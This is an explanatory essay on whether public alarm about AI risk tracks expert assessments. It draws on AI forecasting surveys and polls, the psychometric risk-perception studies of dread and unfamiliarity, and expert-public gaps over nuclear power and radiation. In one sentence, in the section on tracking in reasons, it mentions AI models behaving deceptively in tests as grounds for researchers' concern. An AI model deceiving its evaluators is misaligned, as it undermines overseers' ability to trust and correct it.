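# Why public alarm about AI risk does or does not track expert risk assessments

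## What would it mean for public alarm to track expert assessment?

Risk perception research studies how people judge dangers, and why the public and specialists often judge them differently. Its classic case is nuclear power, which much of the public feared more than the engineers did. AI does not fit this pattern well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, while the median member of the public gave 35%. Yet in September 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In another American poll that month, about two-thirds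 of respondents saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

Both results can be right. The forecasting question had a threshold and a deadline, which the Quinnipiac question lacked. An accident that kills 50 people also falls far short of threatening human survival. The forecasters had to give a number, while the people polled chose among phrases running from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". Judging whether public alarm tracks expert assessment therefore requires defining alarm, specifying whose assessment is meant, and deciding what would count as tracking.

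### Hazard, risk and alarm

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Risk, in the technical sense, combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's capabilities and dangers with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines both words in much this way. An AI model that can write malicious code is a hazard as soon as it exists. The size of the risk depends on who gets hold of the model, whether they use it for an attack, and what the attack would damage.

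Risk analysts have not agreed on a much tighter definition of risk. In the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) thought a single agreed definition unrealistic and offered seven, along with several ways to measure risk. One of the simplest measures is expected loss, which is probability multiplied by damage. A certain loss of 100 lives and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 both come to 100 expected deaths. Many people would fear the 1% chance more, without having made any mistake in arithmetic. Aven and colleagues call expected losses informative for large populations and for individual risk, "but not otherwise", and a single catastrophe that may or may not happen is very different from a large population of similar accidents.

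Perceived risk is how risky a person judges something to be. Psychologists usually measure it by asking for a rating on a scale, but people have different things in mind when they give that rating. In work from the early 1980s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that experts' ratings of risk correlated closely with technical estimates of deaths per year. When lay people were asked to estimate deaths per year, their answers were somewhat similar to the technical estimates. But their ratings of "risk" also depended on other things, such as whether the hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations, so they and the experts were answering different questions. The three psychologists did not think experts were entitled to settle which question was the right one, because choosing a measure of risk means deciding which harms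 matter most, and scientists have no special insight into that.

Alarm is the strength of a person's worry about a hazard, as measured by surveys, and is narrower than perceived risk. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues describe fear, anxiety and dread as immediate gut reactions to a risk, distinct from the emotions a person expects to feel once the outcome is known. Weber (2006) argued that these gut reactions often correspond poorly to statistical measures of a risk, in an attempt to explain why most people felt so little about global warming.

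A survey answer of "very concerned" can't be converted into a probability, because it mixes how likely the person thinks the harm is, how bad they think it would be, and how easily they worry. Someone may be almost certain of catching a cold next winter and feel no concern at all. A person who puts the chance of human extinction at 2% may reasonably be very concerned, since 2% of eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths.

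A second confusion comes from reporting both public concern and risk estimates as percentages. Suppose 100 people all believe that AI has a 2% chance of ending humanity, and 73 of them find that concerning. A pollster would report 73%, and a forecaster who collected their estimates would report 2%. The 73% is a share of people and the 2% is a chance of an event, so it makes no sense to ask whether the Quinnipiac figure is larger than the experts' 62%.

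Even when a poll asks about likelihood, the answers may be a poor measure of worry. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue. They may not have thought it through, or calling something "likely" on a survey may commit people to very little. Either way, judged likelihood and political priority are separate measurements.

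Expert assessment means a judgment of risk by people with relevant knowledge, and for AI the choice of experts matters a great deal. A machine learning researcher knows how the systems work, but an economist may know more about how AI will affect wages. Forecasting studies often add superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They may know little about AI, and their record covers mostly short-term events.

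Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. Measuring calibration requires a long series of forecasts, and no one can measure it for a worry, because "somewhat concerned" does not predict any particular frequency.

### Four senses of tracking

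Public alarm might track expert assessment in that the public is about as worried as experts are, ranks the risks in the same order, becomes more or less worried when experts do, or worries for the same reasons. People who argue about whether the public is "right" about AI often mean one of these but cite evidence about another.

Tracking in level means that the public and experts judge a risk to be equally large. This is the most natural sense of tracking and the hardest to test, because it needs a common scale. If both groups give a probability for the same event by the same date, researchers can subtract one from the other. They can't do this if the public gives a worry rating of 7 out of 10 and experts give a probability of 5%.

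Public alarm tracks expert assessment in ranking when both groups put the risks in the same order, whatever ratings they give them. In the invented example below, two groups rate five AI risks from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). The example shows how much tracking in ranking can differ from tracking in level.

| AI risk (invented ratings) | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scams using faked voices and video | 9 | 7 |
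| Cyberattacks | 8 | 5 |
| Job losses | 7 | 4 |
| Help with making biological weapons | 6 | 2 |
| Loss of human control over AI | 5 | 1 |

The public rates every risk higher than the experts do, with an average of 7.0 against 3.8. But both groups rank the risks in the same order, from scams at the top to loss of control at the bottom. Spearman's coefficient, the usual measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items. Every *d* here is zero, so the coefficient is 1, its maximum. If the experts had swapped two neighbouring risks, it would have been 0.9.

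The table does not show whether the public has overreacted in this example. The public may believe that all five dangers are greater, or its members may use the top of the scale more freely. Slovic and colleagues noticed that one person may feel strongly and still avoid extreme numbers, while another with milder views uses them often. When they reanalyzed their own data to compare individuals, they converted each person's risk ratings into ranks, which removes differences in scale use but unavoidably also removes any real difference in level.

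Two groups can also give the same average rating but rank the risks differently. Suppose a third group rates the same five risks 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, in order from scams to loss of control. Its average is 7.0, the same as the public's, but its ranking is the exact reverse, with a coefficient of −1. A newspaper that compared only the averages would report perfect agreement. A government deciding which of the five risks to spend money on first would get opposite advice from the two groups. If it were instead deciding how much to spend on AI safety overall, as against flood defences, the level of the ratings would matter and the ranking would not help.

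Tracking in change means that alarm and expert assessment move in the same direction when the evidence changes. The public could be far too worried on average and still pass this test. *Dynamic Processes in Risk Perception* (Loewenstein and Mather, 1990) compared public concern about nine social problems with the actual severity of each problem over time. Researchers could do something similar for some AI risks. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion, so one could check whether worry about online fraud also rose (though the figure covers all such crime, with or without AI). No such record exists for an AI catastrophe, so researchers can only compare changes in public worry with changes in expert opinion. Expert opinion does change, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters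 Update Their AI Timelines* describes one such revision.

Public alarm may change by different amounts in different groups. The share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. An average of the two groups would show a moderate rise and hide the difference between them.

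Tracking in reasons, the most demanding sense, means that people worry because of the same mechanisms and evidence that lead experts to their estimates. A person who fears AI because of a film about killer robots may give the same risk rating as a researcher who fears it because AI models have behaved deceptively in tests, but the agreement is a coincidence. New evidence would probably end it, since a successful method for detecting deception should reassure the researcher but would not affect the filmgoer's fear. People can also disagree with experts about risk because they expect AI to advance at a different pace. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey in which the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, by 2030, while the median member of the public expected this in 2037. Someone who expects weaker AI might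 well expect fewer AI disasters without thinking that powerful AI is any safer than experts think it is.

### Estimates from counts and estimates from judgment

In older disputes about risk, researchers could often check both public and expert estimates against recorded deaths. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, chance alone would typically shift the total by about 200 in either direction (the square root of 40,000), or half a percent, if the deaths were independent. An expert who estimates next year's deaths from this record may be off by some thousands if driving habits or the weather change, but not by a factor of ten. The evidence on X-rays is less direct. Researchers count extra cancers among people who received larger doses and use a model to estimate the risk from the small dose of a medical scan. The model is open to argument, but it still rests on counted illness. If most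 people believed that chest X-rays killed more patients than car crashes killed drivers, they would be wrong about the deaths, whatever one thought of their feelings about radiation.

Some AI risks are becoming countable in this way. Bengio and colleagues judge that there is now robust empirical evidence of harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity weaknesses. For risks that depend on future AI capabilities, they say, the evidence comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. An AI catastrophe, meaning an AI-caused event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, has never happened, so there are no cases to count.

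An expert can still state a probability for an AI catastrophe, but it is a different kind of probability from one based on accident records. Aven and colleagues distinguish the two. A frequentist probability is the fraction of times an event would occur if the same situation were repeated endlessly, and a long accident record allows a good estimate of it. A subjective probability is a degree of belief. Giving an event a 5% chance in this sense means being as unsure about it as about drawing a red ball from an urn in which 5 of 100 balls are red. The two converge as records accumulate, since a sensible person revises her belief to fit them. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2010 risk lexicon, quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Value of Statistical Life*, makes the same point. No such records accumulate for an AI catastrophe. An expert's belief may still be very well informed by laboratory results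 and the history of other technologies, but its accuracy depends on the expert's reasoning because there is no record of outcomes to correct it.

The lack of statistics on AI catastrophes also affects the public. Weber describes two ways people come to feel at risk. Personal experience of the harm, usually repeated, is more effective than thinking through a statistical summary, which typically comes from experts. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so only the second way is available, and experts can offer forecasts but not statistics.

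Experts and forecasters give very different estimates of AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A member of the public who agreed with one group would differ from the other by a factor of more than 160. Some of this gap may come from how the question is asked. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on a separate survey of extinction forecasts, cautioned that researchers know little about how to elicit such numbers.

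A gap between the public and experts does not by itself show who is wrong about AI, and waiting may not show it either. Suppose experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, the median expert's figure in the 2026 survey for a world of rapid AI progress, and the public put it at 1%. If 2050 arrives without a catastrophe, an onlooker who initially found the two forecasts equally credible should shift only from an even split to about 49% for the experts and 51% for the public, because the experts had given that outcome 95% and the public 99%. The smaller accident that the 2026 survey asked about first is more informative, because the forecasts are far apart and near the middle of the scale, at 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The onlooker's confidence in the experts' figure should rise from 50% to 64% if that accident happens by 2050, and fall to 37% if it does not.

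## How did dread and unfamiliarity come to explain public fear of technology?

Before psychologists began asking people about technological dangers, an engineer used accident records to study which risks people accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr (1969) assumed that society had found, by trial and error, an acceptable balance between the benefits of technology and the deaths it causes. If so, researchers can infer which risks people accept from the death rates they already live with, without having to ask them.

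Starr compared the death rates from a few activities with the monetary value of their benefits. For the same benefit, people seemed willing to accept risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives. The risk they accepted also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be about eight times as deadly and still be accepted.

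Other writers often cited these results as if they were laws of behaviour, but the data behind them were thin. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's numbers and found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the accepted risk by 3.5 for voluntary activities and by 64 for involuntary ones. Once they had removed natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit, the involuntary line was fitted to three points, for cars, airliners and electric power. The two lines also crossed, so the ratio between them depended on the level of benefit. The points themselves could shift greatly with the method used to estimate benefit. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100.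 Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk probably mattered, but they considered any numerical ratio speculative.

Accident records also leave out what people believed at the time. Someone who took up driving in the 1920s was responding to how dangerous cars seemed. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues therefore asked people about their beliefs directly. Their 1978 study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, began the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings.

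The 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. According to *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), which later repeated the study, some participants judged only the risks and others only the benefits. They ranked the items, gave the lowest a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky or beneficial. They then said how much safer each item would have to become to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could become and still be acceptable. Finally, they rated each item on nine seven-point scales.

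Participants thought most of the risks were too high, and the risks they perceived had little to do with the benefits they perceived. These answers did not fit Starr's view that society had already balanced its risks against its benefits. Starr was right that people tolerate more danger from things they value, since participants called higher risks acceptable when the benefits were greater. But their tolerance depended on several qualities of a risk, and whether people chose to run it was only one of them. In their review of this work, Slovic and colleagues also list familiarity, control, the potential for catastrophe, fairness and how well people understand the risk.

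### Ranking 30 hazards

The 1978 study had no experts to compare with the public. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) added a group of 15 people who worked professionally on risk assessment. It also included three lay groups: League members, college students, and members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people. Everyone rated the risk of death from each of the same 30 items, again starting from a 10 for the least risky. The table gives the ranks of ten of the items, where 1 is the riskiest.

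| Activity or technology | Experts | League members | Students | Active Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Handguns | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Police work | 17 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Pesticides | 8 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Surgery | 5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Mountain climbing | 29 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Electric power | 9 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Swimming | 10 | 19 | 30 | 17 |
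| X-rays | 7 | 22 | 17 | 24 |

The League members and the experts differed most on nuclear power, which the experts ranked as less dangerous. But the experts ranked X-rays, swimming, surgery and electric power as more dangerous than any of the lay groups did.

The complete rankings also show that results for "the public" depend on which group is surveyed. Spearman's rank correlation with the experts is 0.59 for the League members, 0.64 for the students, and 0.54 for the Active Club. The correlation between the students and the Active Club is 0.67, so the students agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with a club of local business people. Nuclear power alone accounts for a fifth of the squared rank differences between the League members and the experts, so anyone who judged the two groups' agreement by this one technology would underestimate it.

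Slovic and his colleagues then compared the ratings with technical estimates of how many people each activity killed in a year, which they found for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings correlated with these estimates at 0.92, against 0.62 for the League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The experts' ratings shared 85% of their variation with the estimates, and the lay groups' ratings shared between 25% and 38%.

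One possible explanation is that lay people did not know how many people die from different causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which students and League members estimated the yearly deaths from 41 causes. They had a fair idea which causes killed the most and the fewest people, but they also made large errors. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many, and they wrongly believed that homicide took more lives than diabetes.

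The League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, though they also estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an average year. Ignorance of the death toll therefore can't explain their fear. They were apparently thinking about the possibility of an unusually deadly year when they rated the risk.

The researchers tested this by asking people by what factor the deaths from each activity would increase in a particularly disastrous year. Multiplying each answer by the same person's estimate for an average year gives the number of deaths that person expected in a disastrous one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment published in 1975, had estimated that the worst credible accident would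 cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it in a given year were about 2,000,000 to 1 with 100 reactors running.

An analyst calculating expected deaths would multiply 3,300 deaths by an annual chance of one in two million and get less than 0.002 deaths a year, too few to affect any ranking. A person who thinks mainly about the accident itself, and expects it to kill 100,000 people, will rank nuclear power near the top. The two death tolls are not perfectly comparable, because the 3,300 counts only prompt deaths, while some respondents may have included cancers that appear years later. Still, Slovic and his colleagues concluded that the potential for disaster explained much or all of the difference between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll. Disaster potential explained little about most of the other 29 items, which rarely kill many people at once.

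### From nine ratings to two dimensions

To find out what else mattered, the researchers asked all four groups to rate the 30 items on nine qualities: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether skill or care can prevent the harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

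The four groups rated the qualities similarly, and all of them, including the experts, put nuclear power at or near the bad end on nearly every one. League members' and students' risk ratings could be predicted almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95, from how much dread an item evoked, how likely a mishap was to kill, and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities, so only the public counted nuclear power's frightening qualities as part of its risk.

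Many of the nine qualities tend to occur together. For example, people who run a risk voluntarily usually seem to understand it and to have some control over it. The psychometric studies relied on factor analysis, which uses this overlap to replace many ratings with a few.

The researchers first average each rating over the people in a group, which gives a table of 30 hazards by nine qualities. They then standardize each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If *z*(*i*, *j*) is the standardized rating of hazard *i* on quality *j*, the correlation between qualities *j* and *k* is the average of *z*(*i*, *j*) × *z*(*i*, *k*) over the 30 hazards. The nine qualities form 36 such pairs.

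The next step is to find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the nine qualities on which the hazards differ most when the squares of the weights add up to 1. The second component is the weighted sum on which they differ most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If there were only two qualities, newness and poor scientific understanding, and they correlated at 0.8, the component that adds them together would hold (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%, of their joint variation. One number per hazard could then replace two with little loss of information. If the correlation were zero, neither component would hold more than half the variation, so one number could not adequately replace two.

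The components from this step are often hard to interpret because each mixes many qualities. The researchers therefore rotate the axes, keeping them at right angles, until each quality lies mostly along one axis. They then map each hazard by its position on the rotated axes.

Two dimensions were enough to describe the 1979 data, and they looked the same for all four groups. One combines dread, catastrophe and certain death. The other combines newness, delayed effects and poor understanding by both scientists and the people exposed. Researchers call them "dread risk" and "unknown risk"; "unfamiliarity" here means the second. Researchers choose the names for these computed dimensions, whose contents have shifted somewhat between studies. Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that involuntary exposure belonged with unfamiliarity in 1978. Later work added lack of control and unfair distribution to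 dread.

*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) contains the best-known map of hazards. It places 81 of them using 18 qualities, with dread increasing to the right and unfamiliarity increasing upwards. Bicycles, swimming pools and power mowers, which are familiar and which few people dread, are at the lower left. Microwave ovens and water fluoridation, which are less understood but not very frightening, are at the upper left. Nuclear war and nerve gas accidents, which people dread but feel they understand, are far to the right. Radioactive waste and nuclear reactor accidents, which are both dreaded and unfamiliar, are at the upper right.

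A hazard's position on the map predicts fairly well how the public will respond to it, and the horizontal axis, dread, is the main predictor. According to Slovic and colleagues, the more dread a hazard evokes, the riskier lay people think it is, the more they want its risks reduced, and the stricter they want regulation to be.

Unfamiliarity seems to matter most after an accident. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people treat an accident as information about what may happen next. They learn little from a train crash, since everyone knows that trains sometimes crash, but an accident in a poorly understood system may mean that the engineers have misjudged the whole technology. On this account, it is reasonable to react strongly to an accident that hurts nobody. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for example, caused no immediate deaths but did great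 damage to the nuclear industry. Some analysts had proposed measuring the social cost of an accident that kills *N* people as *N* raised to a power greater than 1, which makes one accident with 100 deaths worse than 100 accidents with one death each. Any formula of this kind gives zero when nobody dies, so it cannot account for the damage from Three Mile Island.

### Feelings about a technology

The map shows which hazards people fear, but not how they reach those judgments. According to a later theory, the affect heuristic, people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their overall good or bad feeling about it. The more someone likes nuclear power, for example, the safer and more useful they will judge it to be.

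The theory predicts that the riskier people judge a technology to be, the less beneficial they will judge it, even though actual risk and benefit probably tend to rise together, because people abandon technologies that are both dangerous and useless. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported this inverse relationship in 1994 and linked it to whether a person felt favourably or unfavourably about the technology. In experiments that Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson reported in 2000, people who had less time to reason before answering showed a stronger inverse relationship. When the experimenters gave people information only about a technology's benefits, many also changed their minds about its risks. These experiments are better evidence for the theory than the correlation is, because an actual inverse relationship between risk and benefit could produce the correlation even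 if feelings played no part, but would not explain why time pressure strengthens it.

The inverse relationship does not appear everywhere. Fox-Glassman and Weber's replication lists average risk and benefit ratings for 30 hazards, and the correlation between them works out at only 0.06. Nuclear power was rated high on both. This is a weak test of the affect heuristic, because separate groups rated risks and benefits, and each was told to disregard what the other was rating. A 1983 study by Tiemann and Tiemann, described by Slovic and colleagues, found that people differ in how they relate risk to benefit. Some respondents saw highly beneficial activities as low in risk, as the heuristic predicts, while others saw the same activities as both risky and highly beneficial. A third group attended mainly to risks and a fourth mainly to benefits.

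### Averages and individuals

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued from the 1990s onwards that psychometric researchers had greatly exaggerated how much their studies explained. The original researchers averaged ratings across people before analysing them. When Sjöberg analysed individual ratings, the usual dimensions explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk, compared with very large shares in studies of averages.

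Both results can come from the same data, depending on whether the ratings are averaged. Suppose each person's rating of a hazard combines a shared part, which follows the dread the hazard generally evokes, and a part peculiar to that person. If the shared part has a variance of 1 across hazards and the personal part a variance of 3, dread explains 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, of the variation in one person's ratings. Averaging over 40 people leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the variance of the personal part by 40, to 0.075, provided that the personal parts are independent of one another. Dread then explains 1/1.075, or 93%, of the variation in the average ratings, even though no individual's ratings have changed.

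Averaging out individual differences made sense for the psychometric researchers, who wanted to know why the public fears some technologies more than others. The 93% figure is correct for differences between hazards and misleads only when read as a finding about differences between people. Slovic and his colleagues had raised this problem in the early 1980s, when they began to study whether maps built from group averages also hold for individuals. Their review also cites a Dutch study in which people differed substantially in how much weight they gave each dimension. Sjöberg's criticism therefore limits what the theory can explain but does not refute it. The limit matters a good deal for AI, because a poll about AI covers a single hazard, and a theory of why hazards differ does not explain why one respondent is terrified and another calm.

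Sjöberg also objected to using dread as an explanation. Respondents rate whether a hazard is one that people have learned to live with or one they greatly dread "on the level of a gut reaction". Someone who already thinks nuclear power is very risky will naturally choose the dread end. The rating may then be another measure of perceived risk, or a result of it, so a high correlation between the two would not be surprising. Ratings collected at a single moment can't show whether dread or perceived risk comes first. The objection is weaker for qualities such as newness or the number of people killed at once, which a person can judge without feeling anything.

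The two dimensions also depend on the questions asked. A factor analysis can find only what the rating scales contain, and Sjöberg reported that he could explain more by asking whether a technology tampers with nature, a question missing from the original nine. When McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995) applied the method to dangers to the environment, they found five dimensions, including the effect on other species and how avoidable the harm was. Other psychologists asked people how similar pairs of hazards were instead of using prepared scales. In a study by Johnson and Tversky, people grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although homicide's ratings on the usual qualities were very different. The defenders accepted results like these. Slovic and colleagues wrote that there is "no universal cognitive map" and that people keep several perspectives on hazards at once. They claimed only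 that their own map predicts perceived risk and the demand for regulation.

People may oppose a technology for reasons other than the risk they perceive in it. A person may resist a nuclear plant because she distrusts the company or sees no need for the electricity. Cole and Withey (1981) noted that researchers generally assumed perceived risk weighed heavily in such decisions but had no data on how heavily.

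### The experts in the comparison

In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies that compared how experts and the public judge risks. They found little good evidence for the well-known claim that experts judge risks differently, or that they judge them more accurately. The expert samples were often small, and few of the studies allowed for differences in age, sex or education between the groups, which may affect how people see risk.

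The 1979 study is open to most of these complaints. Its 15 experts included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a biochemist. They rated 30 items, from skiing to contraceptives, and nobody specializes in all of them. On most items they were educated laypeople with a professional habit of thinking about death rates. That habit alone may explain the correlation of 0.92, in which case the correlation reflects how risk analysts use the word "risk" rather than what nuclear engineers or surgeons know.

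Using the technical estimates to show that the experts were right is also somewhat circular. The toll from handguns comes from counting victims, but the figure for nuclear power came from models that risk analysts had built, so agreement from other risk analysts is not independent evidence for it. An official review of the Reactor Safety Study concluded in 1978 that the study had understated its own uncertainty, but could not tell by how much. *Facts vs. Fears* places this among other cases of expert overconfidence. In one of them, seven well-known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed, and each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer. All seven ranges missed it, which would happen once in 128 tries if the ranges were well calibrated and the errors independent.

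The defenders could answer Rowe and Wright with studies of specialists in their own field. In 1992, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic compared toxicologists with the public. The toxicologists paid close attention to the dose of a chemical, while many lay people thought any exposure to a cancer-causing substance was dangerous. The two groups differed in their reasons as well as their ratings, on a subject the experts had studied. But the study does not show that experts in general see risk as expected deaths.

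Slovic and his colleagues never claimed that the difference proved the public wrong. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein called lay people's idea of risk much richer than that of most technical experts.

The wording of the original task weakens this defence. The researchers asked people to rate only the risk of dying. If lay people let unfairness or gut feeling affect their answers, they were not answering the question, even though those concerns may be sensible when deciding what to build. The potential for catastrophe is different, because a small chance of 100,000 deaths is part of the risk of dying. Much of the disagreement over nuclear power was therefore about how bad an accident could be and how likely it was, which are questions of fact rather than definition. The next accident could provide evidence on them.

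### The same study 35 years later

The early studies used small groups of Americans in the late 1970s, when nuclear power was unusually controversial, so their results might have been specific to that period. In August 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online, keeping the same 30 items and nearly the same wording. They excluded eight people who were plainly not reading the instructions.

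People ranked the risks in almost the same order as in 1978. Handguns came first, with an average rating of 77, followed by nuclear power at 64, smoking and fire fighting at 56, and motor vehicles at 50. Dread and unfamiliarity again summarised the nine qualities. Dread had become more influential, and it now depended more on whether people choose a risk and can control it.

This is an impressive result for a psychological theory, because the participants were more varied than the League members and had lived through decades of new technology and round-the-clock news. But Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed group averages, as the original researchers had, and recruited no experts. Their replication therefore does not answer Sjöberg's criticism or Rowe and Wright's.

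Stable perceptions of risk can also be out of date. Fox-Glassman and Weber note that the actual risks of many of the 30 items had changed since the 1970s. If a hazard becomes safer and people still rank it where their parents did, their perceptions are reliable, in that a psychologist can reproduce them, but they do not follow the evidence. A ranking can also stay the same because the underlying risks change only moderately or all fall together. Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing changes in perceived risk with changes in deaths for each hazard.

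## How did public and expert views compare on nuclear power, GM food and nanotechnology?

The risk professionals who ranked nuclear power 20th of 30 hazards in 1979 did not specialise in radiation, but surveys have found that radiation experts also disagree with the public. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) describes surveys in which the public sees high risk in nuclear power and nuclear waste, but much lower risk in medical X-rays and in radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses. Most radiation experts rate nuclear power and waste as less risky than the public does, and X-rays and radon as more risky.

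### Nuclear power and other radiation

A Belgian comparison, *Radiation risk perception* (2014), shows the same reversal between 1,020 lay people and 332 experts whose work regularly exposes them to radiation. The experts saw more risk than the public in X-rays and natural radiation, and less in nuclear waste and accidents at nuclear installations, so they were not simply playing down every risk in their field.

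Long experience does not seem to explain the gap between experts and the public. According to *The differences in perception of radiological risks* (2013), even new employees in the nuclear sector saw more risk in X-rays than in a nuclear accident. Either training quickly changed their views or the industry attracts people who already think this way. The kind of expert also matters. In *Risk perception of ionising radiation among hospital personnel*, 81 professionals at five Belgian hospitals rated the risk of X-rays to an ordinary citizen lower than the public did, perhaps because they see X-rays help patients every day.

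In the United States in the 1980s, experts were far more concerned about radon than the public was. In *Unfinished Business*, a 1987 study by the Environmental Protection Agency, experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. Roper polls of the public put radon at or near the bottom of a list of 25. The agency has since attributed about 21,000 American lung cancer deaths a year to radon. Few people worry about the gas, even though it is invisible and its harm takes decades to appear, both of which are features of unfamiliar risks. Slovic argues that people accept some radiation because they trust those who manage it and benefit directly from it. This fits X-rays well, but nobody manages radon or benefits from it. People may be calm about radon because it is natural and they have no company to blame.

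The public and experts disagree more about how much damage a nuclear accident would do than about how likely one is. The Dutch public health institute RIVM found that both groups considered a serious accident very unlikely, but many members of the public, unlike the experts, expected one to cause many deaths and deformities, even far away. When American researchers asked people in the 1970s to describe a typical reactor accident, the answers resembled the aftermath of a nuclear war. Experts had probably contributed to these images, since the earliest technical assessments described worst cases with tens of thousands of deaths and devastation over an area the size of Pennsylvania. Some of the public's fear may therefore have reflected an assessment that experts had since revised.

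Nuclear power has now been in use long enough to test public and expert views of its risks. In *The Lancet* in 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that electricity from coal in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh), gas about 3, and nuclear power less than 0.1. One TWh supplies roughly 100,000 American homes for a year. Most of the coal deaths come from air pollution, so the estimate depends on a model of how pollution affects health, just as estimates of radiation deaths depend on a model of how radiation affects health.

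The death rate for nuclear power depends heavily on the toll from the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. About 30 people died within months. United Nations agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed, and some critics of nuclear power put the total as high as 60,000. Reactors worldwide have produced roughly 100,000 TWh, so these totals come to 0.04 and 0.6 deaths per TWh. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan adds about 0.02, nearly all of it from the evacuation rather than radiation. Even using the critics' figure, coal causes about 40 times as many deaths per TWh as nuclear power.

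The experts did less well at estimating the chance of an accident. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the probability of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's reactors have since run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so that estimate would imply about one such accident. There have been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more would have been about 8%. This record is weak evidence against the estimate, particularly because the study examined only American designs. Still, the public had some reason to doubt the experts' odds, even though most of the disasters people imagined were far worse than what happened.

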